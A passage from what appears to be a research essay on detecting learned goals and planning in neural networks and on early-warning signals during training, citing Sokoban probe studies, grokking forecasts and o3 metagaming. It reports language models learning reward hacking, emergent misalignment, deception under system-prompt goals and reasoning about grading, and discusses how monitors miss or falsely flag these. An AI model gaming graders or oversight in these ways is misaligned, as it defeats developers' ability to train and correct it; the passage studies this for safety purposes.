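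## Does a goal that predicts behaviour exist inside the network?

When the description gap favours a goal, it is tempting to conclude that the network contains that goal and works towards it, but that requires three more things to be true:

- Something in the network's activations represents the goal.
- The network uses this representation to choose its moves, for example by comparing where different moves would lead.
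- The representation keeps controlling the network's behaviour in new situations and after further training.

None of these follows from the length of a description. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al.) defines an optimiser as a system that runs an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective, so even a network that wins every game might not be one.

### AlphaGo without its search

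AlphaGo combined several networks with a tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves before choosing one. Its policy network assigns a probability to each move in a position in a single pass, and its value network estimates who will win. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), no single component came close to the whole system's rating of about 3,000 on the Elo scale of playing strength. Even so, the policy network alone is strong enough that "it wants to win" describes its moves well.

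The policy network that guided AlphaGo's search had learned to predict human players' moves from millions of positions on an online Go server. Those players were trying to win, so a good imitation of them also looks like an attempt to win. AlphaGo's developers trained a copy further by rewarding it for winning, but the original network was better at suggesting moves for the search.

In later Go programs, the policy network learns roughly what share of the search each move received. A comment on *is alphago actually a consequentialist utility maximizer* points out that this share differs from the move's chance of winning. A type of move that usually fails but is occasionally brilliant may be worth searching even though it wins less often on average.

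"Win", "play like a strong human" and "suggest moves worth searching" therefore all describe such networks fairly well. Positions where these goals predict different moves could show which one predicts best, but not how the network chooses its moves. It might compare future positions somewhere in its layers, or recognise patterns that usually go with good moves. Two networks that gave every move the same probability would have identical description gaps, even if one looked ahead and the other recognised patterns.

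A network's outputs can also give conflicting evidence about its goal. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) examined AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learns by playing against itself. AlphaZero played much worse without search. In one position, its policy output chose a winning move while its value output predicted a loss. Someone looking for the network's goal in the value output would have found an estimate that didn't match the chosen move.

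### When the mechanism matters

One reply is that the mechanism doesn't matter. Dennett asked only that predictions succeed, so if "it wants to win" keeps predicting a network's moves, developers can rely on that description whatever the layers compute. I think this holds in situations similar to those tested.

It is less convincing for new situations. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One looks ahead and the other looks up each position in a table, but they could make exactly the same moves. If the rules then change so that three in a row loses, the program that looks ahead still plays perfectly, while the one that uses the table plays terribly.

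The example assumes that the first program is given the new rule. A trained network might have the old rule fixed in its weights, in which case it would plan towards outcomes that now count as losses. For the mouse, a better test is to keep the goal the same and change the maze, because memorised routes would fail. Behaviour in unfamiliar mazes can therefore reveal something about the mechanism, but only for the kinds of change tested.

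The mechanism also matters if training continues. Suppose developers start rewarding the mouse for reaching water. If its goal and its route-finder are separate parts of the network, a small change to the weights could redirect all of its navigation. If it instead has a separate habit for each situation, training may have to change the habits one at a time. A network with a separate goal could be easier to correct, but it could also acquire a bad goal quickly without losing its skill.

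### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

The most direct evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of how moves change the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board.

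Bush and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to extract particular information from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it. Each probe could also predict that the event would never happen.

The probes worked well even when they used only the 32 numbers for the square they were classifying. In the middle layer, the box probe's F1 score, averaged over its five possible outputs, was about 0.93, where 1 is perfect. A probe given only the contents of the square scored about 0.25. The probes' outputs usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and often changed when the first version was impossible. The network's plans became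 more accurate when it had to wait five steps before moving.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the activations to mark the short route as "never" and point the network towards the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the network solved the level by the long route.

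| Edited layer | Player takes the long route | Box takes the long route |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| Second | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| Third | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Random edits of similar size succeeded 28% to 34% of the time for the player and 4% to 32% for the box. The plans therefore help cause the moves.

The network also formed plans in some unfamiliar situations, including levels with extra boxes and even levels where the player was missing. It found another route when a new wall blocked the planned one, but it sometimes kept to the old plan when a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route.

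### When the plans appear

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million of the network's 250 million training moves. They trained new probes at each checkpoint because the future moves the probes predict change when the network's behaviour changes. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the network solved if it had to wait five steps before starting.

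The probes' scores improved mostly early in training. They rose together with the benefit from waiting, and the network benefited reliably only once the probes could read its plans well. This is good evidence that the plans and the planning-like behaviour developed over the same period. However, many abilities improve early in training, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one caused the other.

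In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network, which began to benefit from waiting within 70 million training steps. After that, the benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones. A developer who tested only medium levels might have concluded that the network was planning less.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same network, traces much of the planning process in its weights. Some of the numbers for each square stand for moving a box in a particular direction. The weights extend these planned moves from square to square, and negative signals travel back from obstacles along a route until the route disappears. When two directions compete on one square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

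This competition appeared suddenly. Its pattern of weights was absent for the first 10 million training steps and complete by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through the 2-billion-step run. The connections kept getting stronger afterwards, but their pattern stayed the same.

But the researchers knew which connections to follow only because they had already studied the finished network, and grokking's progress measures have the same limitation. Bush and colleagues' probes are more practical for monitoring, because anyone with a guess about what a plan looks like can train them at any checkpoint.

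### The goal inside can differ from the goal that fits

In Sokoban, a player loses 0.1 points for each step, so "push the boxes to the targets by short routes" is a natural description of a good player. But Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network represents the length of the routes it plans. The network extends its plans one square at a time, so shorter routes usually connect first, and it then suppresses the others.

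To test this, they started the network with two partly completed routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. "Take the shortest route" predicts the network's behaviour well in ordinary levels, but the network's internal preference is closer to "take whichever route connects first." The difference is harmless here, though a behavioural test on ordinary levels could easily have missed it.

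The two papers also disagree about whether the network is an optimiser. The 2024 paper distinguishes having a plan (a sequence of future actions) from searching (generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the best). Taufeeque and colleagues found strong evidence of a plan but concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search, partly because they couldn't find a value for each plan in its activations. The 2025 paper treats the strength of competing routes as a kind of value and says the network is a mesa-optimiser. Whether that counts as an explicitly represented objective depends on how strictly one reads Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The evidence that the network plans is much stronger than the evidence that it contains a separate goal.

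### A planner can lose control of the move

Even a working planner inside a network doesn't always determine what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally uses search. Without search, the network reached ratings of about 2,100 to 2,300 on the chess site Lichess. Earlier research had found that the network represents future moves and uses them when it solves puzzles.

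Sandmann and colleagues converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move. In 8,648 puzzles, some middle layer gave the correct move but the final output was wrong. The usual signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles. In 97% of them, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move more highly than the one after the move it chose.

Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its later layers favoured safe moves too strongly. When they adjusted the activations to weaken this bias, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

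To describe the Leela network by a goal, researchers would have to count these moves as mistakes or add a preference for safety to the goal. If their explanation covered only the look-ahead circuit, they would predict the wrong move. Researchers who find a planner inside a network therefore still need to check how much it affects the output.

### Classifying a policy by its likely origin

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera tried to avoid searching for a particular goal. Their classifier only estimates the probability that a policy came from some random reward function rather than being picked at random itself. The policy's goal-directedness score is that probability expressed as odds, so a probability of 80% gives odds of 4 to 1 and a score of 4.

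They tested this on 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy ever stayed in the same state. Policies made from reward functions did so less often and could reach more states. Staying put less often is a sensible sign of purpose, but a very short rule, "keep moving", could produce the same behaviour.

Xu and Rivera also compared dense rewards with sparse ones, which are close to zero nearly everywhere. They reasoned that a policy has to look further ahead to do well when rewards are rare. To imitate this difference in a language model, they trained versions of Llama-2-7B on maths problems, correcting either every token (a word or part of a word) or one random token in each text. A classifier trained on these models' activations could also tell the two kinds apart in models trained on a different set of maths problems.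 It placed models corrected on ten tokens per text between the two.

This shows that training leaves a detectable trace, but sparse reward is a doubtful proxy for having a goal. The mouse that Elliott and colleagues studied was rewarded only for reaching the cheese, yet in its drift stage it moved up and left without using its input. Conversely, a mouse that received a small reward for every step towards the cheese could learn to seek it very reliably. Correcting one random token is even further from giving a model a distant goal, because it changes how much feedback the model gets without changing how far ahead it has to plan.

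### Reading maps and future positions

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model that received each grid as text. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance, which suggests that it wasn't relying on a preference for certain directions.

The model was less consistent when the grid contained a key. If a locked door blocked the way, it always collected the key and reached the goal. With no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. "Reach the goal" describes these moves well, but adding some attraction to keys makes the description more accurate.

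Probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. The map could help distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief, because a move that makes no sense on the real grid may make sense on the model's map. The activations contained more about the layout and later moves before the model reasoned in text, and more about the next move afterwards, so a probe applied only after the reasoning could miss a longer plan. The study examined one finished model, so it can't show when any of this developed.

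In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied changes during training. Their agents foraged in arenas of 96 by 96 squares but saw only 9 by 11 squares at a time. They received reward for keeping up their health, food, water and energy. Without a built-in map, they learned to explore a new arena and later return directly to places where they had found food. They favoured food patches they had used less.

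Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained simple decoders to estimate an agent's past and future positions from its internal state, and the estimates became more accurate as the agent's training progressed. This is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban edits. An agent's future position is partly predictable from where it is and how it usually moves, and nobody changed the decoded positions to see whether the agent went somewhere else. In some experiments, the researchers also trained the network to report its own position, which would make position easier to decode.

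### Comparing the crossover with the start of planning

None of these studies measured the description gap, so nobody knows whether planning and the crossover would appear together. If researchers measured both at the same checkpoints, the order would narrow down the possible explanations:

| Order | Most direct explanation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Both appear together | Planning makes the behaviour goal-directed | Many abilities improve at once; the checkpoints are too far apart |
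| Planning appears first | Plans form before they control many moves | Another part of the network overrides them; researchers scored the wrong goal; the rival rules include a planner |
| The crossover comes first | Habits or recognised patterns produce goal-directed behaviour | The probe looked for the wrong kind of plan; nobody found a short enough rule |

In the Sokoban network, saving 40 evenly spaced checkpoints over 2 billion steps would leave 50 million steps between them. The competition between routes formed within 9 million steps, so any behavioural change up to 30 million steps later would first appear at the same checkpoint. Researchers would need much closer checkpoints early in the run to tell whether the competition or the behavioural change came first.

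A match in a single run would also be weak evidence, because it could be a coincidence. Coincidence would be much less likely if some runs learned to plan much later than others and the crossover was delayed by a similar amount each time. Mehendale and Chopra could make this kind of comparison because their networks grokked at very different times.

Editing the network would provide stronger evidence still. At each checkpoint, researchers could erase the plan, record the moves again and recalculate the gap. If the goal-based description lost its advantage, the plan was probably responsible for that advantage; otherwise, something else was producing the goal-directed behaviour.

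The test would need a control, because almost any serious damage makes a network play worse. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the stored values in 37 randomly chosen channels that carry plans, the network's success rate fell by 41.3%. Erasing them in the 37 channels that don't carry plans reduced it by 10.5%.

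## Would the crossover come early enough to warn?

The crossover can serve as a warning only if developers detect it before the outcome they want to prevent. The checkpoint where the goal became the shorter description is easy to identify once a run has finished. It is harder to detect the crossover during training, while there is still time to act, and to avoid false alarms in other runs.

### What a warning has to do

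Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, argues that researchers should score early-warning indicators as forecasts. An indicator sees a training run only up to the present and may raise one alarm. Scoring it takes:

- an event, which the researchers define before the run starts
- the lead time from the alarm to the event
- the miss rate, which is the share of runs with the event that raise no alarm
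- the false-alarm rate, which is the share of runs without the event that raise an alarm anyway
- a comparison with simple baselines, such as the loss curve or the number of training steps.

The length of the warning depends heavily on how the event is defined. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, trained small networks to work out how deeply brackets are nested. With one random seed, which fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training, accuracy on unseen sequences first reached 95% at step 600, but didn't stay above 98% for three tests in a row until step 2,900. The alarm came at step 200, so its lead time was 400 steps by the first definition and 2,700 by the second.

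Estimating a false-alarm rate requires runs in which the event never happens, and many studies have few or none. Howe also distinguishes runs in which the event could never happen from runs in which it would have happened with more training. In the second kind of run, an apparent false alarm may have been an early warning.

### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose a company carries out 1,000 training runs, and in 10 of them the network develops a goal that the developers would want to stop. An indicator catches 9 of those 10 but also flags 5% of the other 990 runs, which is about 50. About 85% of its alarms are therefore false.

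| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 9 | 90% |

Running a second test after each alarm would help if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If the second test also catches 90% of real cases and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, about eight correct alarms and two or three false ones remain.

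Testing many checkpoints makes a false alarm more likely. If each of 50 checkpoints has a 2% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one during the run is 64%. Neighbouring checkpoints usually resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but it can still exceed the 2% rate for a single checkpoint.

Small experiments also can't establish that a false-alarm rate is low. Howe's best alarm stayed silent in all 33 runs designed so that the event couldn't happen. An alarm with a true false-alarm rate of 8.7% would still stay silent in all 33 runs one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 such runs without a false alarm.

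### The gap moves when the behaviour does

The description gap depends only on behaviour, so it can't detect a half-built planner that doesn't yet affect the network's moves. It would also have missed the early changes in grokking's internal progress measures. On ordinary inputs, the gap will tend to detect a goal when the goal starts to show in the network's behaviour.

The crossover may still come early enough to warn of some events. In the small maze, the goal-based description became shorter than the policy table once the mouse found the best move about 58% of the time, which is before an event defined as finding it 95% of the time. But someone who already suspects that the mouse seeks cheese can get the same warning just by plotting how often it takes the best move. Comparing description lengths is more useful than that plot when there are many candidate goals, or when a simple rule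 might explain the same moves.

Looking inside the network doesn't guarantee an early warning either. The local learning coefficient of the mouse's network rose just as its regret fell. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) found something similar in language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They trained the models further on data such as risky financial advice, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. Every 10 steps, they measured how far the model's activations had moved along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking. They used these measurements to estimate the share of the model's answers that were misaligned.

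Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed only 4 of the 217 checkpoints at which more than 6% of answers were misaligned, while a monitor based on training loss missed 47% of them. But their monitor rarely gave advance warning: in the 24 runs that crossed the 6% line, the alarm came before the crossing in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. They therefore recommend it mainly as a light check for deciding when to run a more demanding test. It also needs recalibration for new models, because the same kind of monitor missed every checkpoint above the 6% line in one 14-billion-weight model until they refitted it.

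### The slope before the crossing

If the gap has risen steadily from −800 bits, developers could extend the line to estimate when it will reach zero. This works in the invented mouse example because the gap was assumed to rise at a constant rate. Real networks often have long plateaus, as the mouse trained by Elliott and colleagues did, and the slope on a plateau is close to zero until the change has begun.

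Noise is another problem. Suppose the gap rises by 5 bits between checkpoints, and each measurement has a standard error of 20 bits. The difference between neighbouring measurements then has a standard error of 28 bits, so a real rise will often look like a fall. Averaging over more checkpoints reduces the noise but delays the warning.

The closest evidence on slopes is discouraging. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tracked spectral entropy, which measures how evenly the variation in a network's activations spreads over different directions. It is 1 when the variation is equal in every direction and 0 when it all lies along one, and it falls as networks grok modular arithmetic. The level of entropy helped to predict how many training steps remained before grokking, but the speed of its fall predicted this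 worse than always guessing the average.

Howe found much the same for behaviour. Small language models improved slightly at copying repeated text before they suddenly became good at it, but this early improvement was almost uncorrelated with when the jump came (−0.03). Neither study measured a description gap. The slope of that gap could be more informative, but nobody has shown that it is.

### Tests that separate goals sooner

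If nearly all the training mazes have the cheese in the corner, a gap measured on them hardly changes when the mouse switches from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese. Developers could instead score every checkpoint on mazes with the cheese elsewhere, long before the network is used on many such mazes.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) provide the best evidence that results on unusual tests can change before ordinary behaviour does. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, they trained a language model with 14 billion weights to write programs and rewarded it for passing a flawed set of automatic tests. The model eventually learned reward hacking, which here means passing the tests without solving the problem.

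At each checkpoint, the researchers also showed the model a fixed set of finished programs that passed the flawed tests but failed a complete set. They asked whether each program solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and how it could exploit them. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The overall score was the share of programs for which all three answers got at least 4.

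This score reached 0.35 near step 124. About 40 steps later, near step 164, hacking reached 25% of the model's programs and stayed there. The score also gave information that the current hack rate didn't. Among checkpoints where the model hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high scores averaged a 37% hack rate 20 steps later, while those with low scores averaged 5%.

Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, so the 40 steps did not come from a forecast fixed in advance. A lower threshold for the hack rate itself would also have given an earlier alarm. In their data, the current hack rate helped predict the later one, unlike the early improvement in copying that Howe measured.

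The questions also test what the model understands, which may differ from what it will do. When the researchers switched to the complete tests after step 180, hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the score stayed at about 0.73. The score was a false alarm as a forecast of hacking under the new reward, but it did reflect something real. When they brought back the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

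For the description gap, the equivalent would be a set of situations in which the intended goal and the feared one lead to different actions. Choosing these situations requires a guess about the feared goal. They would give extra warning only if the network acted on that goal in them before it did so elsewhere.

### Extrapolating from a formula

A formula fitted to earlier runs might predict the crossover even while behaviour shows no change. The N* formula for in-context learning is one candidate, but Wurgaft and colleagues didn't use it to forecast unfinished runs.

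Truong and colleagues tried to forecast grokking with

steps remaining = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65,

where H is the current spectral entropy and 0.609 is its average value when their networks grokked. An entropy of 0.75 gives about 9,700 steps. An entropy of 0.65 gives about 1,260. But the 95% interval for a single run is about 6,000 steps either way, so at 0.65 the forecast can't distinguish a network that is about to grok from one with thousands of steps to go.

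They also report an average warning of 12,370 steps, measured from when the forecast first came within 20% of the right answer. Someone watching the run wouldn't know when that happened. A sharp fall in entropy, which an observer could recognise at the time, came 1,020 steps before grokking on average.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) forecasts, before training starts, when half of the programs will be hacks. Its simulator gives each training problem three probabilities, for a correct program, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step it draws some programs, then adjusts the probabilities according to patterns learned from real runs. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of estimates for when hacks will reach half.

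Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-weight model and used it on eight new training set-ups for a 4-billion-weight model. Its median predicted date was off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the same set-up were off by 23.5%, because the timing varied so much from run to run. They then used the simulator to choose an order of training problems that nearly doubled the time before hacking took over.

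This forecast relies on a detector for hacking and on earlier runs in which hacking happened. A similar forecast of the crossover would need earlier runs in which a goal came to describe the network's behaviour better than a rule.

### Geometric signals of grokking

Xu's alarm comes from the shape of the loss around the current weights. Take two small batches of training data, A and B. Update the weights on A and then B, go back, and update them on B and then A. If the loss surface is simple, the order makes little difference. The commutator defect measures how much difference it makes:

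D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖),

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of weights, and ηg_A and ηg_B are the sizes and directions of the individual updates. The alarm sounds when D reaches ten times its early value and also exceeds a fixed minimum.

Xu tested this on the bracket task and on SCAN, where a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and at least 14 of the 15 bracket runs. In the slowest SCAN run, the alarm came at step 3,000 and grokking came at step 115,000.

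Even with such a long lead, the alarm is little help in predicting when the event will come. Two SCAN runs with the same settings both raised the alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at 16,000. Xu fits the SCAN lead times with 0.149 × t^1.18, where t is the grokking step. Nobody knows t in advance, so the formula can't be used to predict the lead during a run. For any t above about 39,000, it also gives a lead longer than t itself.

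The false-alarm rate is unknown too. Xu reports no false positives in six control runs, but this means that none of the controls grokked, not that none raised the alarm. In earlier arithmetic experiments, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked, well past the tenfold growth that forms part of the alarm's criterion.

In *ILDR*, Golwala (2026) looks at the network's representations instead. ILDR is the average squared distance between the centres of different classes of answer, divided by the average squared distance of individual examples from the centre of their own class. It rises as examples with the same answer cluster together. The method raises an alarm when ILDR reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

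In eight runs of modular multiplication, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before accuracy on unseen problems passed 95%, with an average of 950. But accuracy was probably already rising when the alarm came. In four of five separate runs, it was above 30% only 200 steps after the alarm, while guessing would give about 1%. Calculating ILDR requires the correct answers to unseen problems, so anyone who can calculate it can also measure accuracy on those problems. An alarm set at 10% accuracy, for example, might have come almost as early.

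The lead also vanished when Golwala trained on 40% or 50% of the problems instead of 20% or 30%. Golwala attributes this to the representations reorganising just as the network generalises when data is plentiful. The choice of step 3,000 as the baseline could explain it equally well. Those networks grokked at steps 3,000 and 3,100, so the signal had almost no time to rise above its baseline value.

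### Forecasting individual runs

Howe carried out the most careful test so far, on small language models learning to copy. If a text has contained "A B" and A appears again, a network with an induction head can use the earlier pair to predict B. Induction heads build on a simpler component, the previous-token head, which picks out the token just before the current one. Howe used the formation of a previous-token head as the warning sign.

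The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different seeds. They learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps earlier, with a median of 975. Runs with earlier alarms nearly always learned to copy earlier (a rank correlation of 0.977). The best possible threshold on the training loss ranked the runs just as well, but its median lead was only 50 steps.

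Counting steps is a harder baseline to beat than the loss. Anyone who had seen these runs could guess step 6,525 for the next one before training started, and would probably be wrong by no more than about 900 steps. The alarm is more precise. Howe used 15 of the runs to calculate a 300-step window after the alarm that should contain the event 90% of the time. The window contained the event in all 15 of the other runs.

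Howe then committed publicly to the rule before testing it on new runs. The event fell within the window in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. The rule would have failed in other settings, because halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the time between the alarm and the event. The alarm's relative position was more stable, at about 84% of the way to the event.

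The revised rule predicts the event between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step, and it was right in all five runs of another blind test. But its window is much wider. After an alarm at step 5,500, the window runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480, most of the range over which the original 30 networks learned to copy. The revised rule is therefore hardly better than counting steps in familiar settings, but it is more useful when a change of settings has made the old step counts irrelevant.

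### Runs designed to fool the alarm

Howe also trained networks that couldn't learn to copy, either because their training text had no repetition or because they had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head. None of them triggered the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which a previous-token head is useful for other reasons, and trained 10 more networks that couldn't learn to copy. All 10 triggered a false alarm. A stricter alarm that also required some actual copying gave no false alarms, and in runs where copying did develop, it still gave a median lead of 1,900 steps.

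The mouse experiment would need similar checks for false alarms. A network rewarded only for reaching the corner might still learn to find routes, so an alarm based on route-finding would wrongly signal that it had started to seek cheese. Researchers could also train a network that can't see the cheese. If its description gap for "go to the cheese" crossed zero, a flaw in the test situations or the rival rules would be the cause.

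Before the language experiments, Howe tested indicators on 466 grokking runs, with several failures. One indicator, a spectral probe, used how variation inside the network spreads over different directions. It needed no labels and had a lead of 34,200 steps in the first validation. In a preregistered confirmation, with criteria published beforehand, it raised false alarms in new runs that had learned the wrong structure. Within individual runs, it had mostly been detecting Howe's own changes to the training process.

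Another forecaster had a median lead of 10,400 steps with few false alarms. When Howe changed the training method, its lead fell to zero because it relied on features that the change disrupted. If developers tune an alarm to rarely go off on their past runs, it may also fail to warn them when a new training method produces something important.

These failures are a reason to be cautious about other spectral indicators. Hennick and Corlouer (2026) derived early-warning indicators, including one they call heat capacity, and applied them to four kinds of transition, but according to Howe they report no lead times, calibration, false-alarm rates or comparison with baselines. The entropy signal that Truong and colleagues used has a known counterexample in a simpler type of network, where entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the usual threshold, but the network didn't generalise in 80,000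 steps.

The studies that followed individual runs vary widely in scale and in how well they guard against lucky thresholds:

| Study | Networks | Runs with the event | Runs without it | Choice of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | Up to 1.5 million weights | 27 | 6, alarms not counted | Taken from earlier work |
| Golwala | One-layer transformers | 8 in the main test | None without an intervention | Set in advance on one seed |
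| Truong and colleagues | One-layer transformers | 10 in the main test | 1, of another type, with a false alarm | Fitted to the same runs |
| Nghiem and colleagues | 7–9 billion weights | 24 | 12, no false alarms | Set on other data sets |
| Howe | Two-layer transformers | 80 | 33, no false alarms for the combined alarm | Preregistered, with three blind tests |

Howe's evidence is the strongest on every point except scale, but it comes from a single author, who preregistered the tests in a personal code repository, and it covers only one ability. The alarm was possible only because earlier researchers had analysed induction heads and found what they depend on. Nobody has identified a comparable precursor for a stable goal.

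### Jumps that come from the measurement

Some transitions may look sudden only because of how people measure them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many abilities seem to appear abruptly in larger models because the tests give no credit for partly correct answers. The same thing can happen during training. Suppose a mouse has to make 20 correct moves in a row to complete a route. As its accuracy on each move rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, its chance of completing the route rises from 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%. Counting only completed routes can therefore make gradual improvement in single moves look sudden.

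Later evidence shows that this can't explain every jump. Howe examined public checkpoints of the Pythia language models and measured copying by how much repetition improved the model's predictions. This measure, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.02 nats after 1.07 billion tokens of training to 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint examined, after about 2.1 billion. An internal measure of induction heads rose from 0.02 to 0.93 between the same checkpoints. In grokking, the loss on unseen sums also drops suddenly, although loss is a continuous measure.

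The description gap also gives partial credit, because it depends on the probability of every move. Plotting only which description is shorter would remove that partial credit and make even a slow rise look like a sudden jump where the gap crosses zero.

Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a gradual change look sudden, and this may exaggerate the jump in the Pythia models. Suppose the gap rises steadily from −400 to +400 bits between steps 5,500 and 9,500. Checkpoints at steps 5,000 and 10,000 would show a single jump of 800 bits, while checkpoints every 500 steps would show eight rises of 100 bits each. When Xu retrained two networks with more frequent checkpoints, a measure that had seemed to fall smoothly turned out to swing up and down as it fell.

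Checkpoint spacing also limits the lead time. In the same example, the gap crosses zero at step 7,500. If the event comes at step 9,000, frequent checkpoints give 1,500 steps of warning, while sparse ones show the crossover only 1,000 steps after the event. With Howe's median lead of 975 steps and a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, there is only about a 49% chance that a checkpoint falls between the alarm and the event.

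## Trying the measurement on language models

A table of 14,520 entries covers every situation the simulated mouse could face, but a language model has far too many possible prompts to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and a test can sample only a few hundred of them. The direct map therefore has to be a predictor that uses a few features of the prompt, and its score depends on how much effort someone has put into building it.

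The planner is also a problem. A route-finder can work out the mouse's best move for any goal, but no algorithm can calculate the best action for "help the user" in an arbitrary conversation. Researchers could use a second language model to judge which action would serve the goal. But that model was trained on a lot of text about how language models behave, so it may predict what a language model would usually do while appearing to work out which action serves the goal.

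Prompts also supply goals. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, the safety lab Apollo Research found that goals in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) significantly affected how deceptively GPT-5 behaved. A later checkpoint could therefore look more goal-directed just because it follows instructions better.

Finally, one model can act out many characters, and averaging over them can hide a goal. Suppose a model does what earns reward 90% of the time in coding tasks and 10% of the time in chat. Over equal numbers of both, it does so half the time, so describing it by a goal with a single error rate saves no bits over a coin flip. With separate error rates for coding and chat, the description saves 0.53 bits per decision. Each extra character has to add to the length of the description, as each change of goal did for the triangle in the grid world.

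### A version that researchers could run

Scoring decisions is more practical than scoring text. A 500-token reply may take hundreds of bits to record, nearly all of them for its wording. If researchers record only whether the model kept or broke a promise, each decision takes one bit under a predictor that treats both outcomes as equally likely.

The goal to test could be "does what the grader will reward", where the grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs during training. A workable procedure would be:

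1. Before training, write several hundred agentic tasks, in which the model acts by running commands or editing files. Each task leads to a choice between two actions. Vary which action the grader rewards separately from which one the user wants.
2. Build the goal-based predictor from the known reward in each task, plus an error rate.
3. Build several rivals. One uses a fixed rate for each type of task ("breaks promises 30% of the time"). Another copies the choices of the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, which learned mainly by imitation. A third predicts that the model does what the prompt asks.
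4. At each checkpoint, fit the error rates on some types of task and calculate bits per decision on the others.

Each of these choices can bias the result. Tasks that set the grader against the user may make the model reason about grading more than it normally would. Recording only two options means discarding refusals and requests for clarification. Fixed rates are easy to beat, as the policy table was for the mouse. The earlier checkpoint is misleading in another way. It will predict worse after any change in behaviour, even one unrelated to a goal, so a gap measured only against it would tend to rise throughout training.

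The types of task held back for step 4 matter most. Within a single type of task, "do what the grader rewards" and "if the grader rewards option A, choose A" make the same predictions and are about equally long. The goal becomes the shorter description only when it also covers choices that have nothing else in common.

### Reasoning about grading in o3

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of a real training run. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied OpenAI's reasoning model o3 during a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. They define metagaming as reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that goes beyond what the scenario describes.

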